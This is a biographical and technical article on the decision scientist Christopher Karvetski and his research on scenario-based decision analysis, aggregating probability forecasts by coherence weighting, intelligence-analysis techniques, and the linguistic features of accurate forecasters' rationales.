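# Christopher W. Karvetski: career and research on forecasting

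## Training and career, from systems engineering to forecasting

Christopher W. Karvetski is a decision analyst and data scientist who studies how to collect probability forecasts from many people, combine them into one, and measure their accuracy. He is Senior Data and Decision Scientist at Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people who have ranked among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. He trained in mathematics and then in systems engineering, which deals with planning and running large systems as wholes. His first papers were about choosing investments in infrastructure and energy, and he turned to forecasting after his doctorate.

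### Education and posts

The fullest dated record of Karvetski's early career is his profile on Toptal, a marketplace for freelancers, titled *Christopher Karvetski, Developer in Charlotte, NC, United States*. Because the profile is meant to win him work, its descriptions of his achievements deserve some caution, but his published papers confirm several of its entries.

Karvetski earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics at the University of Virginia (2001–05), a master's in mathematical sciences at Clemson University (2006–08) and a doctorate in systems engineering at Virginia (2008–11). As a graduate research assistant, he built models to support US Department of Defense decisions about energy security at its bases. He also worked on statistical models of extreme weather and on the risks of infrastructure investment in developing countries.

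From 2011 to 2013 he was a postdoctoral fellow at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia, where he developed ways to pool many people's judgments into geopolitical forecasts for the US intelligence community. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) lists his address as the university's Department of Applied Information Technology.

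Karvetski then left academic research for Bank of America, where he was a quantitative analyst from 2013 to 2016. He built statistical models to detect money laundering and algorithms to screen for people on watchlists. In 2016 he worked briefly as a data scientist on models to detect gender bias in workforces. Toptal's *Christopher Karvetski*, a second, undated version of the profile, lists the employer as Joonko. He joined Toptal in August 2016.

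The Toptal listing is the only source covering the two years up to November 2018. That month, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) listed his affiliation as BlackSwan Technologies Ltd, without a job title. It is not known when he joined or left the company. By November 2020 he was at KaDSci LLC, the affiliation he used in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, a paper he wrote with the psychologist David Mandel. (Cambridge University Press dates its online copy to January 2023.) KaDSci is a small firm in Fairfax. Its *Research Services* describes its business as decision-support tools that combine data with human judgment.

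Karvetski also used the KaDSci address on *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, a preprint from about 2021 that he wrote with Meinel and others on the reasons forecasters write down. In a footnote, the six authors mentioned that three of them, whom they did not name, had competed as Team KaDSci in a 2019 forecasting contest and had come fourth out of 36 teams. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the contest and gave entrants a running stream of human forecasts to combine with their own data and models. IARPA's official results, *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2*, list the username "Ckar" in fourth place, with a prize of $28,461.54. IARPA published no real name or company beside the username, so Karvetski's part in the result is likely but unconfirmed.

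Karvetski had moved to Good Judgment Inc by October 2021. *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a technical white paper on the accuracy of the company's forecasters, gives a company email address for him. As of 2026, the company's team page lists him under his present title. He has also continued to publish with academics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's publication list (University of Pennsylvania, *Philip Tetlock*) includes two 2024 papers with Karvetski, one on long-range forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics and the other a commentary.

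### Ranking options under several futures

The Virginia papers start from multiple criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for ranking options that are good in some respects and bad in others. In the simplest version, analysts list the criteria, score every option on every criterion (from 0 to 100, say) and give each criterion a weight, so that the weights sum to 1. An option's total is then

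V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ,

where v₁ is its score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on through all m criteria.

The weights are delicate because they depend on assumptions about the future. A town that expects cheap fuel will care less about efficiency than one that expects shortages. Ordinary decision analysis would assign a probability to each possible future, but people may not agree on those probabilities when a choice has to last thirty years. Ram (2012), in a London School of Economics thesis, used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people disagree about how to model the forces at work, what probabilities to give to threats, or how to value the consequences.

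In scenario planning, a practice associated with the oil company Shell, planners write a few coherent stories about the outside world, typically three or four, and discuss how each policy would fare in each story. They do not predict which story will come true. The weakness, as Stewart, French and Rios (2013) pointed out in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, is that planners typically compare policies without formal analysis or any check on consistency.

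Karvetski and his co-authors combined the two methods by having the people involved reconsider how much each criterion would matter in each scenario. They built the scenarios from what they called "emergent conditions", such as an economic disruption or a new kind of threat. The options keep the same scores on each criterion in every scenario.

An invented case with two options and two criteria shows the effect:

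| | Score on criterion 1 | Score on criterion 2 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option X | 80 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Option Y | 40 | 70 | 52 | 61 |

Under the baseline weights, X wins by 8 points. In a scenario that makes the second criterion more important, Y wins by 16. The two options tie at 55 when the weights are equal, so a scenario reverses the baseline ranking only if it pushes the first weight below one half. A planner can see that Y holds up better across scenarios, since it never falls below 52 while X drops to 45. The planner can also see which scenarios matter to the decision, because one that doesn't change the ranking needs no further study for this purpose.

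The method also requires fewer judgments than rescoring every option in every scenario. With ten options, six criteria and five scenarios, full rescoring takes 300 judgments, while scoring the options once and then setting six weights per scenario takes 90 (60 scores plus 30 weights). The difference matters a good deal when the judgments have to come from busy officials.

Karvetski, James H. Lambert and Igor Linkov first applied the approach in *Emergent conditions and multicriteria analysis in infrastructure prioritization for developing countries*, which was published in the *Journal of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* in 2009 and drew on a workshop with more than 50 participants. Two papers from 2011 applied it to coastal engineering and climate change, and to coastal infrastructure in Alaska. *Research and Development Priorities for Energy Islanding of Military and Industrial Installations*,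 a later work on bases that can run on their own power, lists all three papers in its references.

Energy at defence sites was the second main application. Military installations relied on fossil-fuel generators for back-up and had little guidance on how to assess their own energy security. Planners also had competing aims, as they wanted to keep critical missions running, save energy, reduce environmental damage and use more renewable sources. Karvetski, Lambert and Linkov (2011) applied the method to military and industrial installations in *Scenario and multiple criteria decision analysis for energy and environmental security*. So did a book chapter by Lambert, Karvetski, Renae Ditmer, Tarek Abdallah, Melanie Johnson and Linkov (2011), in *Energy Security for Industrial and Military Installations*. In the energy study, economic disruption changed the ranking of technologies more than cyber-threats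 did. This finding does not include an estimate of how likely or how harmful either event would be.

Stewart and colleagues raised the main objection to combining scenarios with criteria in this general way. They reviewed how analysts build up preferences within and between scenarios, and concluded that inappropriate assumptions at either step can introduce bias. Their review built in part on a related 2011 paper by Schroeder and Lambert (Karvetski's regular co-author), but it was not aimed at Karvetski in particular.

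Keeping the scores fixed could introduce a bias. Suppose option X is a diesel generator, criterion 1 is reliability, and the scenario is a fuel shortage. The shortage makes the generator less reliable, but reliability remains at least as important and probably becomes more so. Because X's score of 80 is fixed, the participants can mark the generator down only by lowering the weight on reliability, which would also lower the overall score of a reliable solar array that the shortage doesn't affect. If they raise the weight instead, as they should, the generator's overall score rises even though the shortage disables it.

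Stewart and colleagues proposed treating every pairing of a scenario with a criterion as a separate criterion, which they called a "metacriterion". Reliability in normal times and reliability in a fuel shortage would then be separate items, and the generator could score 80 on one and 20 on the other. This brings back the work that the Virginia method saved, because ten options, six criteria and five scenarios produce 30 metacriteria and again require 300 scores. They also warned against mechanically treating low variation across scenarios as robustness, which is a fair caution about the comparison of X and Y above.

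Karvetski is not known to have published a reply, and by 2013 he was working on forecasts. Later doctoral work at Virginia kept scenario-based preferences and counted Stewart and colleagues among their advocates. It extended the method in a different direction, towards an analysis that planners repeat as the options, criteria and uncertainties change. The objection therefore still stands for scenarios that change how well the options work. Changing only the weights is a poor shortcut in those cases, though it is reasonable where a scenario changes what people care about.

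### The ACE tournament and the Brier score

Scenario analysis doesn't require anyone to state how likely a future is. It also leaves little to check afterwards, because a ranking of investments under four imagined futures never turns out to be true or false. In the work Karvetski joined at George Mason in 2011, participants instead had to estimate the probability of real events, so their estimates could be checked against what happened.

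The setting was Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme that IARPA set up in 2010 and ran as a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters, collected their probabilities on geopolitical questions and competed to combine them into the most accurate estimates. Each question had a fixed set of answers, exactly one of which would prove true. The answers could be yes and no, the candidates in an election, or ranges of a quantity such as a price.

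IARPA sought an improvement of more than 50 percent over the best existing method. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and beat that benchmark by more than 70 percent by the end. Its leaders credited three practices. They trained forecasters in probability, teaching them, for instance, to start with how often similar events had happened before. They put people in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. After the first year, they also moved the most accurate 2 percent into elite teams, whose members became the first superforecasters. The George Mason team finished a "proud if distant second", in the words of its leader, Charles Twardy, on the profile page *Charles R. Twardy*. After the tournament, many of the superforecasters continued forecasting professionally at Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor.

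Scores in the tournament rested on a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. The Brier score takes the gap between the forecast and the truth for every possible answer, squares each gap and adds up the squares. The truth counts as 1 for the answer that happened and 0 for the others, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70 percent to yes and 30 percent to no, and the answer is yes. The score is

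(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

Had the answer been no, the same forecast would have scored 0.98. A 50/50 forecast scores 0.5 either way, complete confidence in the right answer scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong one scores 2. (Some authors count only the yes side of a yes-or-no question, which halves all these figures.)

Because of the squaring, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If the same person exaggerates to 90 percent, the expected score worsens to 0.50, the same as for a forecast of 50 percent. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

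The plain Brier score has two limits. It ignores the order of the possible answers, so on a question about the price of gold, a forecaster who misses by one price range does no better than one who misses by five. IARPA's tournaments used a related rule for such questions that takes distance into account. Raw scores also can't be compared across different questions, because a score near zero is more impressive when most people were badly wrong than when everybody expected the answer. Karvetski and colleagues therefore standardized scores to account for question difficulty before ranking forecasters.

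## Weighting forecasters by the coherence of their probabilities

### The George Mason prediction market

The George Mason team entered ACE with a prediction market, a platform where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Twardy, who led the team, specialized in causal reasoning and Bayesian networks. The project was called DAGGRE, from "Decomposition-Based Aggregative", and George Mason University (2011) announced that IARPA had awarded it a $2.2 million contract to take part.

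DAGGRE built on the ideas of Robin Hanson, an economist at the university. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) explains that Hanson's "market scoring rule" is an automated market maker, a computer program that trades with people so they never have to wait for a buyer or seller. The program posts a probability, which anyone may change, and later pays each trader according to how much the change improved the score. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves a probability from 50 to 70 percent gains 0.32 if the event happens and loses 0.48 if it doesn't. As with the Brier score itself, traders do best on average by posting what they believe.

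The team also wanted traders to be able to bet on how events depend on one another. In *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Laskey and Twardy (2012) gave the example of a trader who may have a view about the correlation between Democratic wins in Ohio and Pennsylvania, as well as about each state. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, far too many to price one by one. Their market therefore used a Bayesian network, a diagram of the direct dependencies between events from which a computer can work out the indirect ones.

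The US government's *ACE Forecasting* page concludes that opinion surveys, aided by algorithms from the tournament, overtook markets as the best way to collect probabilities. DAGGRE's second place is weak evidence for this, because the winning Good Judgment Project also ran markets on Hanson's rule and benefited from its training and elite teams. After ACE, the George Mason team moved to an IARPA programme on science and technology, where it completed its combinatorial market as SciCast, according to Twardy's PhilPeople profile.

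Karvetski's papers at George Mason deal with how to combine probabilities that people state directly. He is not known to have worked on the software of either market.

### How coherence weighting works

The prices in a market like DAGGRE have to be consistent with one another, or traders could make a profit without risk. People asked directly for probabilities have no such constraint and may give an event 70 percent and its opposite 50 percent, although the two must sum to 100. Probabilities that follow such rules are called "coherent". In 2013, Karvetski and colleagues proposed using the size of a person's violations to help decide how much weight to give that person's forecast. His co-authors were Kenneth C. Olson and Twardy, both at George Mason, and David Mandel of Canada's defence research agency.

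Much of the method already existed. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, dealt with experts who contradict themselves or skip questions. They used Osherson and Vardi's 2006 procedure, which moves a person's answers to the nearest coherent set, and improved sports and economic forecasts by giving coherent experts more weight. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, extended the approach to US presidential elections. The 2013 paper added a way to collect the answers. Researchers choose one probability they care about and ask a few related questions, so that they can correct each person's answer and see how coherent that person is. Olson and Karvetski (2013) reported in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting* that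 two extra questions can be enough for a significant gain over a simple average.

Moving the answers to the nearest coherent set is called coherentization. If p₁, p₂, … are the answers a person gave and y₁, y₂, … are the coherentized ones, the person's incoherence is the distance between the two sets:

ι = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²].

Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5. Her answers sum to 1.2, so the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, and her distance from it is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. Ben's answers of 0.3 and 0.7 are already coherent, so his distance is 0.

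Coherentization is certain to reduce the total squared error of Ann's two answers. The total falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. In both cases the reduction of 0.02 is the square of the distance between her original and corrected answers. But one of the two answers can still get worse. If the event happens, her original probability of 0.7 for it is more accurate than the corrected 0.6.

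The next step turns distances into weights. The 2013 paper used

ω = [(M − ι) / M]^β,

where M is the largest distance in the group and β is a number that the researcher chooses. Wang and colleagues had used ω = e^(−βι). In both versions a β of zero gives everyone the same weight, and a larger β favours coherent people more strongly. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the coherentized probabilities. For Ann and Ben, the choices lead to quite different forecasts:

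| Method | Combined probability of the event | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of raw answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain average of coherentized answers | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Exponential weights, β = 5 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Weights from the 2013 paper | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The last row equals Ben's own forecast because the 2013 formula always gives the least coherent person a weight of zero, which in a group of two leaves only the other person's forecast. Weighting therefore makes the forecast better if Ben knows more than Ann and worse if he doesn't. Unlike coherentization, weighting has no mathematical guarantee, and its value depends on whether coherent people tend to be better informed.

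### The fifty–fifty problem

Forecasters who have no idea often answer 0.5, creating a surplus of answers at exactly one half that researchers call the "fifty–fifty blip". Someone who gives 0.5 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite is perfectly coherent, so weighting by coherence would give a pure guess full weight.

Karvetski and his co-authors avoided this problem by asking about a different set of statements. Suppose A and B are two claims that can't both be true, such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon" and "Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the Moon". The probability of "A or B" must then equal the probability of A plus that of B. A person who answers 0.5 to all three is incoherent, since 0.5 + 0.5 is 1. The nearest coherent answers are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, at a distance of 0.289 from the original ones. With exponential weights and a β of 5, this guesser gets about 24 percent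 of the weight of a perfectly coherent person. The coherent answers also express ignorance better, because they give A, B and "neither" equal probability.

### Two experiments with students

The data came from 58 psychology undergraduates, 30 in one experiment and 28 in the other. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) described the design when they reanalysed the data in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. Each student judged the probability that each of 240 statements was true. The statements covered 60 general-knowledge topics, with four on each: A, not-A, B, and "A or B". In the first experiment, students rated one statement from every topic before returning to any topic for another. In the second, they rated all four statements on a topic in a row.

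Coherentizing the answers improved their accuracy, and coherence weighting improved it substantially further. Accuracy also rose when the researchers left the rule about A and not-A out of the weights, as expected from the fifty–fifty problem. Karvetski and colleagues reported an improvement of "up to 30%" over an equal-weighted average of the forecasts. This is the best result among several variants, and it probably reflects both coherentizing and weighting, since the method does both. The figure is not a comparison with a prediction market or with weights based on past accuracy.

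Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. When they are next to each other, anyone who notices the logic can make the probabilities add up without knowing the answer. When they are 60 questions apart, students who are unsure will be less consistent, because it is much harder to stay coherent with an earlier answer. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will still say 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for "either", whatever the order or distance.

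The paper's title includes the phrase "expert forecasts", but the participants were undergraduates, and some of them already knew the answers to the questions. The result is good evidence that coherence can identify people who know a fact, but much less direct evidence about forecasts of world politics, where nobody knows the answer yet.

### Testing a standard technique of intelligence analysts

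Karvetski and Mandel later tried statistical correction in intelligence analysis. After the September 11, 2001 attacks and the mistaken intelligence before the invasion of Iraq, a 2004 US law required analysts to use "structured analytic techniques". One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer devised at the CIA. Analysts list the hypotheses as the columns of a table and the evidence as its rows. They rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, and add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

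Mandel and colleagues gave an example of how ACH can go wrong. Suppose hypothesis A has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, while hypothesis B has three of 0, one of 1 and one of −1. ACH ranks B first because it discards all the evidence in favour of A.

They tested the technique in 2018 on 50 UK intelligence analysts, half of whom had just been trained in ACH and had to use it. The analysts had only 14 months' experience on average. Each read about a detainee from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They also learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of these the detainee had. The analysts then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives answers of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent if each characteristic is treated as independent.

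The four probabilities should have summed to 1, but their sum averaged 1.54 in the control group and 1.77 in the ACH group. The average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one was 0.21 without ACH and 0.26 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Although analysts who used ACH didn't give better probabilities, they were much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the control group.

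Statistical correction reduced error far more. Across all 50 analysts, the average error was 0.23 for the raw answers and 0.15 after coherentization. Averaging the whole group's coherentized answers cut it to 0.09, 61 percent below the raw figure. Averaging three analysts' answers was enough for most of the benefit.

These gains look less impressive given that an analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave every tribe 25 percent would have had an error of 0.135, slightly lower than the typical analyst's after coherentization. Mandel and colleagues also noticed that when they put random numbers through the same procedure, averaging reduced the error about as much as it did for real analysts, because it pulls the estimates towards 25 percent. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the group knew something, because it became steadily more accurate as the researchers averaged more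 analysts but didn't improve with random numbers.

Coherence weighting, the distinctive part of the 2013 method, did slightly worse here than an equal-weighted average. Simply dividing each answer by the sum of the four gave an error of 0.13, lower than the nearest-point correction's. The experiment used only one problem and one set of correct answers, so it doesn't show which correction is better in general.

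Two papers from 2020 tested ACH further. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) compared it with a procedure based on Bayes' theorem, using "mock analysts" as participants. Neither method improved accuracy or helped participants deal with correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Participants who used ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as two independent pieces of evidence, and this tendency was stronger when the overlap was made more obvious. Coherentization and averaging again brought large gains.

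Defenders of ACH could object that real evidence rarely comes as exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave a more realistic task to 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. The participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check expressed in words such as "likely" and two informants with NATO-style reliability ratings. They had already said what probability they attached to each term.

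That allowed the researchers to work out what each person's own numbers implied. Take someone for whom "likely" means 0.75, a weak informant is right with probability 0.55 and an excellent one with probability 0.95. The background check and the weak informant point to a street artist, and the excellent informant to a gang member. The odds of a street artist are then

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 0.193,

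or a probability of about 16 percent. Participants generally stayed much closer to 50 percent than their own numbers warranted, with or without ACH.

The experiment could not measure accuracy, because the cases had no correct answer independent of how each participant interpreted the terms. ACH did not improve coherence. Participants also judged pairs of mirror-image cases, and their answers differed by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. ACH users even gave evidence they considered no better than a coin toss about a third as much weight as evidence they considered certain. But they had received only a one-slide introduction to the technique, so the 2018 experiment with trained analysts is a fairer test of ACH as intelligence agencies teach it. Together, the experiments give no reason to expect ACH to improve probabilities, and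 some reason to think it makes them less coherent.

### When coherence is a misleading signal

In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), Fan, Budescu and colleagues compared several kinds of coherence weighting, both on probabilities that people stated directly and on ones derived from their judgments of how many times likelier one outcome is than another. One of the formulas uses only people's rank, so the second most coherent person gets half the weight of the first, however close the two are in coherence.

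Collins and colleagues then tested the weights of Wang, Karvetski and Fan side by side. Collins and Mandel led the work, and Karvetski was a co-author. They used the students' answers from 2013 and answers from 2,858 people who had worked out probabilities about two imaginary species of turtle. They drew random groups of up to 100 people from each set 1,000 times, and compared weighted averages of the coherentized answers with equal-weighted ones.

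Weighting reduced the average error by as much as 21.4 percent for general knowledge and 38.0 percent for the turtles. Both the weighted and unweighted forecasts had already gone through coherentization, so the comparison isolates the effect of weighting. These are the best results from many combinations, and the largest groups of "students" contained the same 28 or 30 people several times.

Collins and colleagues gave two explanations for the gains. In general knowledge, coherence is a sign of knowledge, because people who know the answer are coherent without trying. In the turtle task, coherence is closer to a cause of accuracy, because participants had all the figures they needed to reach the right answer with Bayes' theorem. This helps to explain why weighting failed with the UK analysts, who also had all the figures. The researchers had measured the analysts' coherence only by whether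 four numbers summed to 1, which the analysts could achieve without using the evidence. The measure in the turtle task included the figures that participants had received, so a coherent answer was usually close to a correct one. Part of the 38 percent gain therefore comes from the design of the task.

Weighting by coherence does harm when people are coherent for the wrong reasons. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon will answer 0, 1 and 1, which is as coherent as the right answer. In the turtle experiments, four people entered 0.5 for everything and were scored as coherent. A β of 100 gives almost all the weight to the most coherent people. At that setting, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four. Collins and colleagues generally preferred Wang's exponential formula to the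 2013 formula, which sometimes became less accurate as the group grew. They also advised researchers to design questions so that guessers can't be coherent by accident.

Their reanalysis also cast doubt on an idea from the 2013 paper, that coherence might identify people who are accurate in general. When they weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small, and they nearly vanished when students had seen related statements together. A student who knows about the Moon landings may know nothing about rivers. Weights based on other questions worked better in the turtle task, where the same skill helps with every answer.

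Forecasters probably need both knowledge of the subject and the ability to combine it properly, as Collins and colleagues suggest. Earlier researchers found that weighting forecasters by coherence improved real forecasts in sports, economics and elections. The method is practical because an organisation can use it by asking a few extra questions, before it has any record of its forecasters' accuracy.

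## What accurate forecasters write when they explain a forecast

Organizers of forecasting tournaments often ask people to explain each probability in a few sentences, called a rationale. Like a coherence check, a rationale is available before the outcome is known, so it could help identify good forecasters early. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to score rationales and compared the scores with the writers' accuracy. The article developed from the preprint on rationales that Karvetski wrote while at KaDSci.

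### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that better forecasters refer more often to comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Someone who starts from a base rate takes what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, while someone who considers only the details of the present case takes the inside view.

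In the preprint, Karvetski and colleagues illustrated the difference with a 2019 question on whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

The second remark leads to a rough probability. The window lasted a little over three months, and about five periods of that length had passed since the end of 2017 without a launch, which suggests a probability well below one half. Counting from the start of 2017 gives a higher figure, because North Korea tested several such missiles that year. Choosing a comparison class still takes judgment, and the authors accepted that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude comparison class.

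The second hypothesis was about "integrative complexity", which psychologists score from 1 to 7. A text scores 1 if it treats the matter as simply right or wrong, and 7 if it explains how several perspectives interact. The complexity can be dialectical, which means weighing conflicting views, often with words like "however", or elaborative, which means adding reasons for the same conclusion, often with words like "moreover".

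On the missile question, one forecaster expected more tests because North Korea was not afraid to test and wanted to show its independence. The software scored this rationale 1.5. Another forecaster argued that North Korea might want attention while President Trump was busy elsewhere, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely. This rationale scored 4.

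Earlier research had linked dialectical complexity to lower confidence and elaborative complexity to higher confidence. Forecasters of world politics are more often overconfident than underconfident, so the authors expected only dialectical complexity to predict accuracy. Earlier experiments had found that training and teamwork improved accuracy, and the authors expected them also to increase dialectical complexity and the use of comparison classes.

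### How the software scored the text

The rationales came from tournaments that IARPA ran between 2010 and 2020. The study used only each person's first rationale on a question, written when the forecaster was new to the problem. It included rationales of at least ten words, from people who had written at least ten such rationales. An existing program, AutoIC, scored their complexity. Another, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, counted words in categories such as tentativeness ("maybe"), the past ("ago") and the future ("soon").

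There was no program for detecting comparison classes, so Karvetski and his coauthors built one. From each of 100 questions in the 2019 contest, they picked one rationale that used a comparison class and one that didn't. This kept the subject matter the same in both groups. If all the examples with comparison classes had been about commodity prices, the program might have treated the word "gold" as a sign of one. They then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to classify rationales by the words in them. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "between". The model estimates the probability that a new rationale contains a comparison class.

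As a check, one author graded more than 300 other rationales from 0 to 3 without seeing the model's scores. The correlation between grades and scores was 0.52, which is good enough for comparing averages over many rationales but not for judging a single one. Because only one person graded the rationales, it is unclear how far other readers would have agreed. The model works from word counts, so its scores don't distinguish an apt comparison class from a misleading one.

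### Results from two tournaments

The first data set came from IARPA's 2019 contest, in which Team KaDSci came fourth. IARPA supplied contestants with forecasts from 537 people hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. These forecasters worked individually but could see one another's forecasts and rationales.

To account for question difficulty, the authors compared each forecast's Brier score with the score of a statistical consensus forecast from the same day. They dropped forecasts made when the consensus was already almost perfectly right, which left 27,507 rationales from 485 people.

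The second set came from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in the ACE tournament and contained 69,263 rationales on 481 questions. For this set, Karvetski and his coauthors standardized each person's score against everyone else's on the same question, then averaged each person's results over a year. This gave 1,948 yearly records, and some people had records for more than one year.

Both main predictions held in both tournaments. Comparison-class use correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in the 2019 contest and 0.32 in ACE. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.28 for dialectical complexity, and 0.17 and 0.28 for overall integrative complexity. No other measure predicted accuracy significantly better than word count. That comparison matters because a longer rationale is more likely to contain words like "however" or "average". In the 2019 data, word count correlated at only 0.12 with accuracy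 but at more than 0.70 with the comparison-class and complexity scores.

These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, and one of 0.32 accounts for 10 percent. Of two people picked at random from the ACE data, the one who used more comparison classes would be more accurate about 60 percent of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves.

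The authors predicted that elaborative complexity would have no link with accuracy. This was not strictly true in the 2019 data, which showed a small positive correlation of 0.11. That was no stronger than the correlation for word count, so it may only reflect length.

In the final year of ACE, forecasters also ticked a box if they thought they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the model's scores. Earlier research on Good Judgment's training had relied on such self-reports, so the model was a better measure.

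### Effects of training and teamwork

Good Judgment had randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. In the preprint's analysis, training raised standardized accuracy by 0.09 and teamwork raised it by 0.18. Among rationales of equal length, training and teamwork each raised the comparison-class score by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised dialectical complexity by 0.04 and teamwork raised it by 0.08, on a scale from 1 to 7.

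The effects are in the hypothesized directions but small. Teamwork raised dialectical complexity by about as much as 13 extra words would. Karvetski and colleagues described training's effect on the use of comparison classes as "strong", which is hard to reconcile with its size. The score rose by less than 0.05, even including the effect of the roughly 16 words that training added to a rationale.

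Superforecasters had the highest dialectical complexity. But Good Judgment had selected them for their accuracy and then put them in teams together, so this part of the comparison isn't an experiment.

Even the comparisons between randomly assigned groups are weaker than they look, because the analysis could include only people who wrote enough. In the first year, Good Judgment assigned roughly 200 people to each condition, but only 14 untrained people working alone met the requirements. If training or teamwork encourages different kinds of people to write, the groups left to compare no longer contain similar people.

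### Which earlier findings held up

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, had already looked for signs of skill in rationales from Good Judgment Open, where anyone can make forecasts. They ranked 2,284 people by accuracy and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500. Models that used only the text put about 70 percent of these people in the right group, against 50 percent for guessing. Leaving out the middle of the ranking made the task easier. With the top and bottom 1,000, the best model classified about 65 percent correctly.

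The 2022 study tried to replicate several of their findings, with mixed results:

| More accurate forecasters used | Zong and colleagues | 2019 contest | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | More | More | No clear difference |
| Quotations | More | No clear difference | More |
| First-person pronouns | More | No clear difference | More |
| Words about the past | More | More | More |
| Words about the future | Fewer (counted together with the present) | Fewer | Fewer |

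Only the findings about time held up throughout. The authors suggested that the other findings may depend on a tournament's rules. For example, quoting a source may matter less when forecasters can all read each other's rationales.

Tentativeness is an especially poor guide to accuracy. Training improved accuracy in ACE but made people write less tentatively. Zong and colleagues had also found that skilled forecasters on Good Judgment Open made more statements expressing uncertainty, but that financial analysts' more accurate earnings forecasts contained fewer.

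Karvetski and colleagues presented a focus on the past as one of the main findings in the preprint's abstract, although a sentence in the discussion reverses the direction. They left this finding out of the published abstract and presented the word categories as something they had explored in addition to their core measures, which seems the right weight to give those categories.

### Does the reasoning improve the forecasts?

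None of these correlations shows that writing about comparison classes makes forecasters more accurate. Diligent people may write better rationales and also follow the news more closely. Training could affect accuracy and style separately, for instance by making people less overconfident and teaching them to mention averages.

An experiment within ACE suggests that people can adopt much of accurate forecasters' writing style on request without forecasting much better. In the fourth year, Good Judgment judged some forecasters on how well their rationales followed its training guidelines, which begin with comparison classes, instead of on their accuracy. These forecasters wrote about a third more than other trained forecasters, and their comparison-class scores rose by about as much as training or teamwork raised such scores. But trained people working alone had an average accuracy of 0.00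 under this rule and 0.01 without it, and trained teams had 0.18 under it and 0.21 without it. A regression across all conditions showed a gain of 0.04 from the rule, less than half the gain from training.

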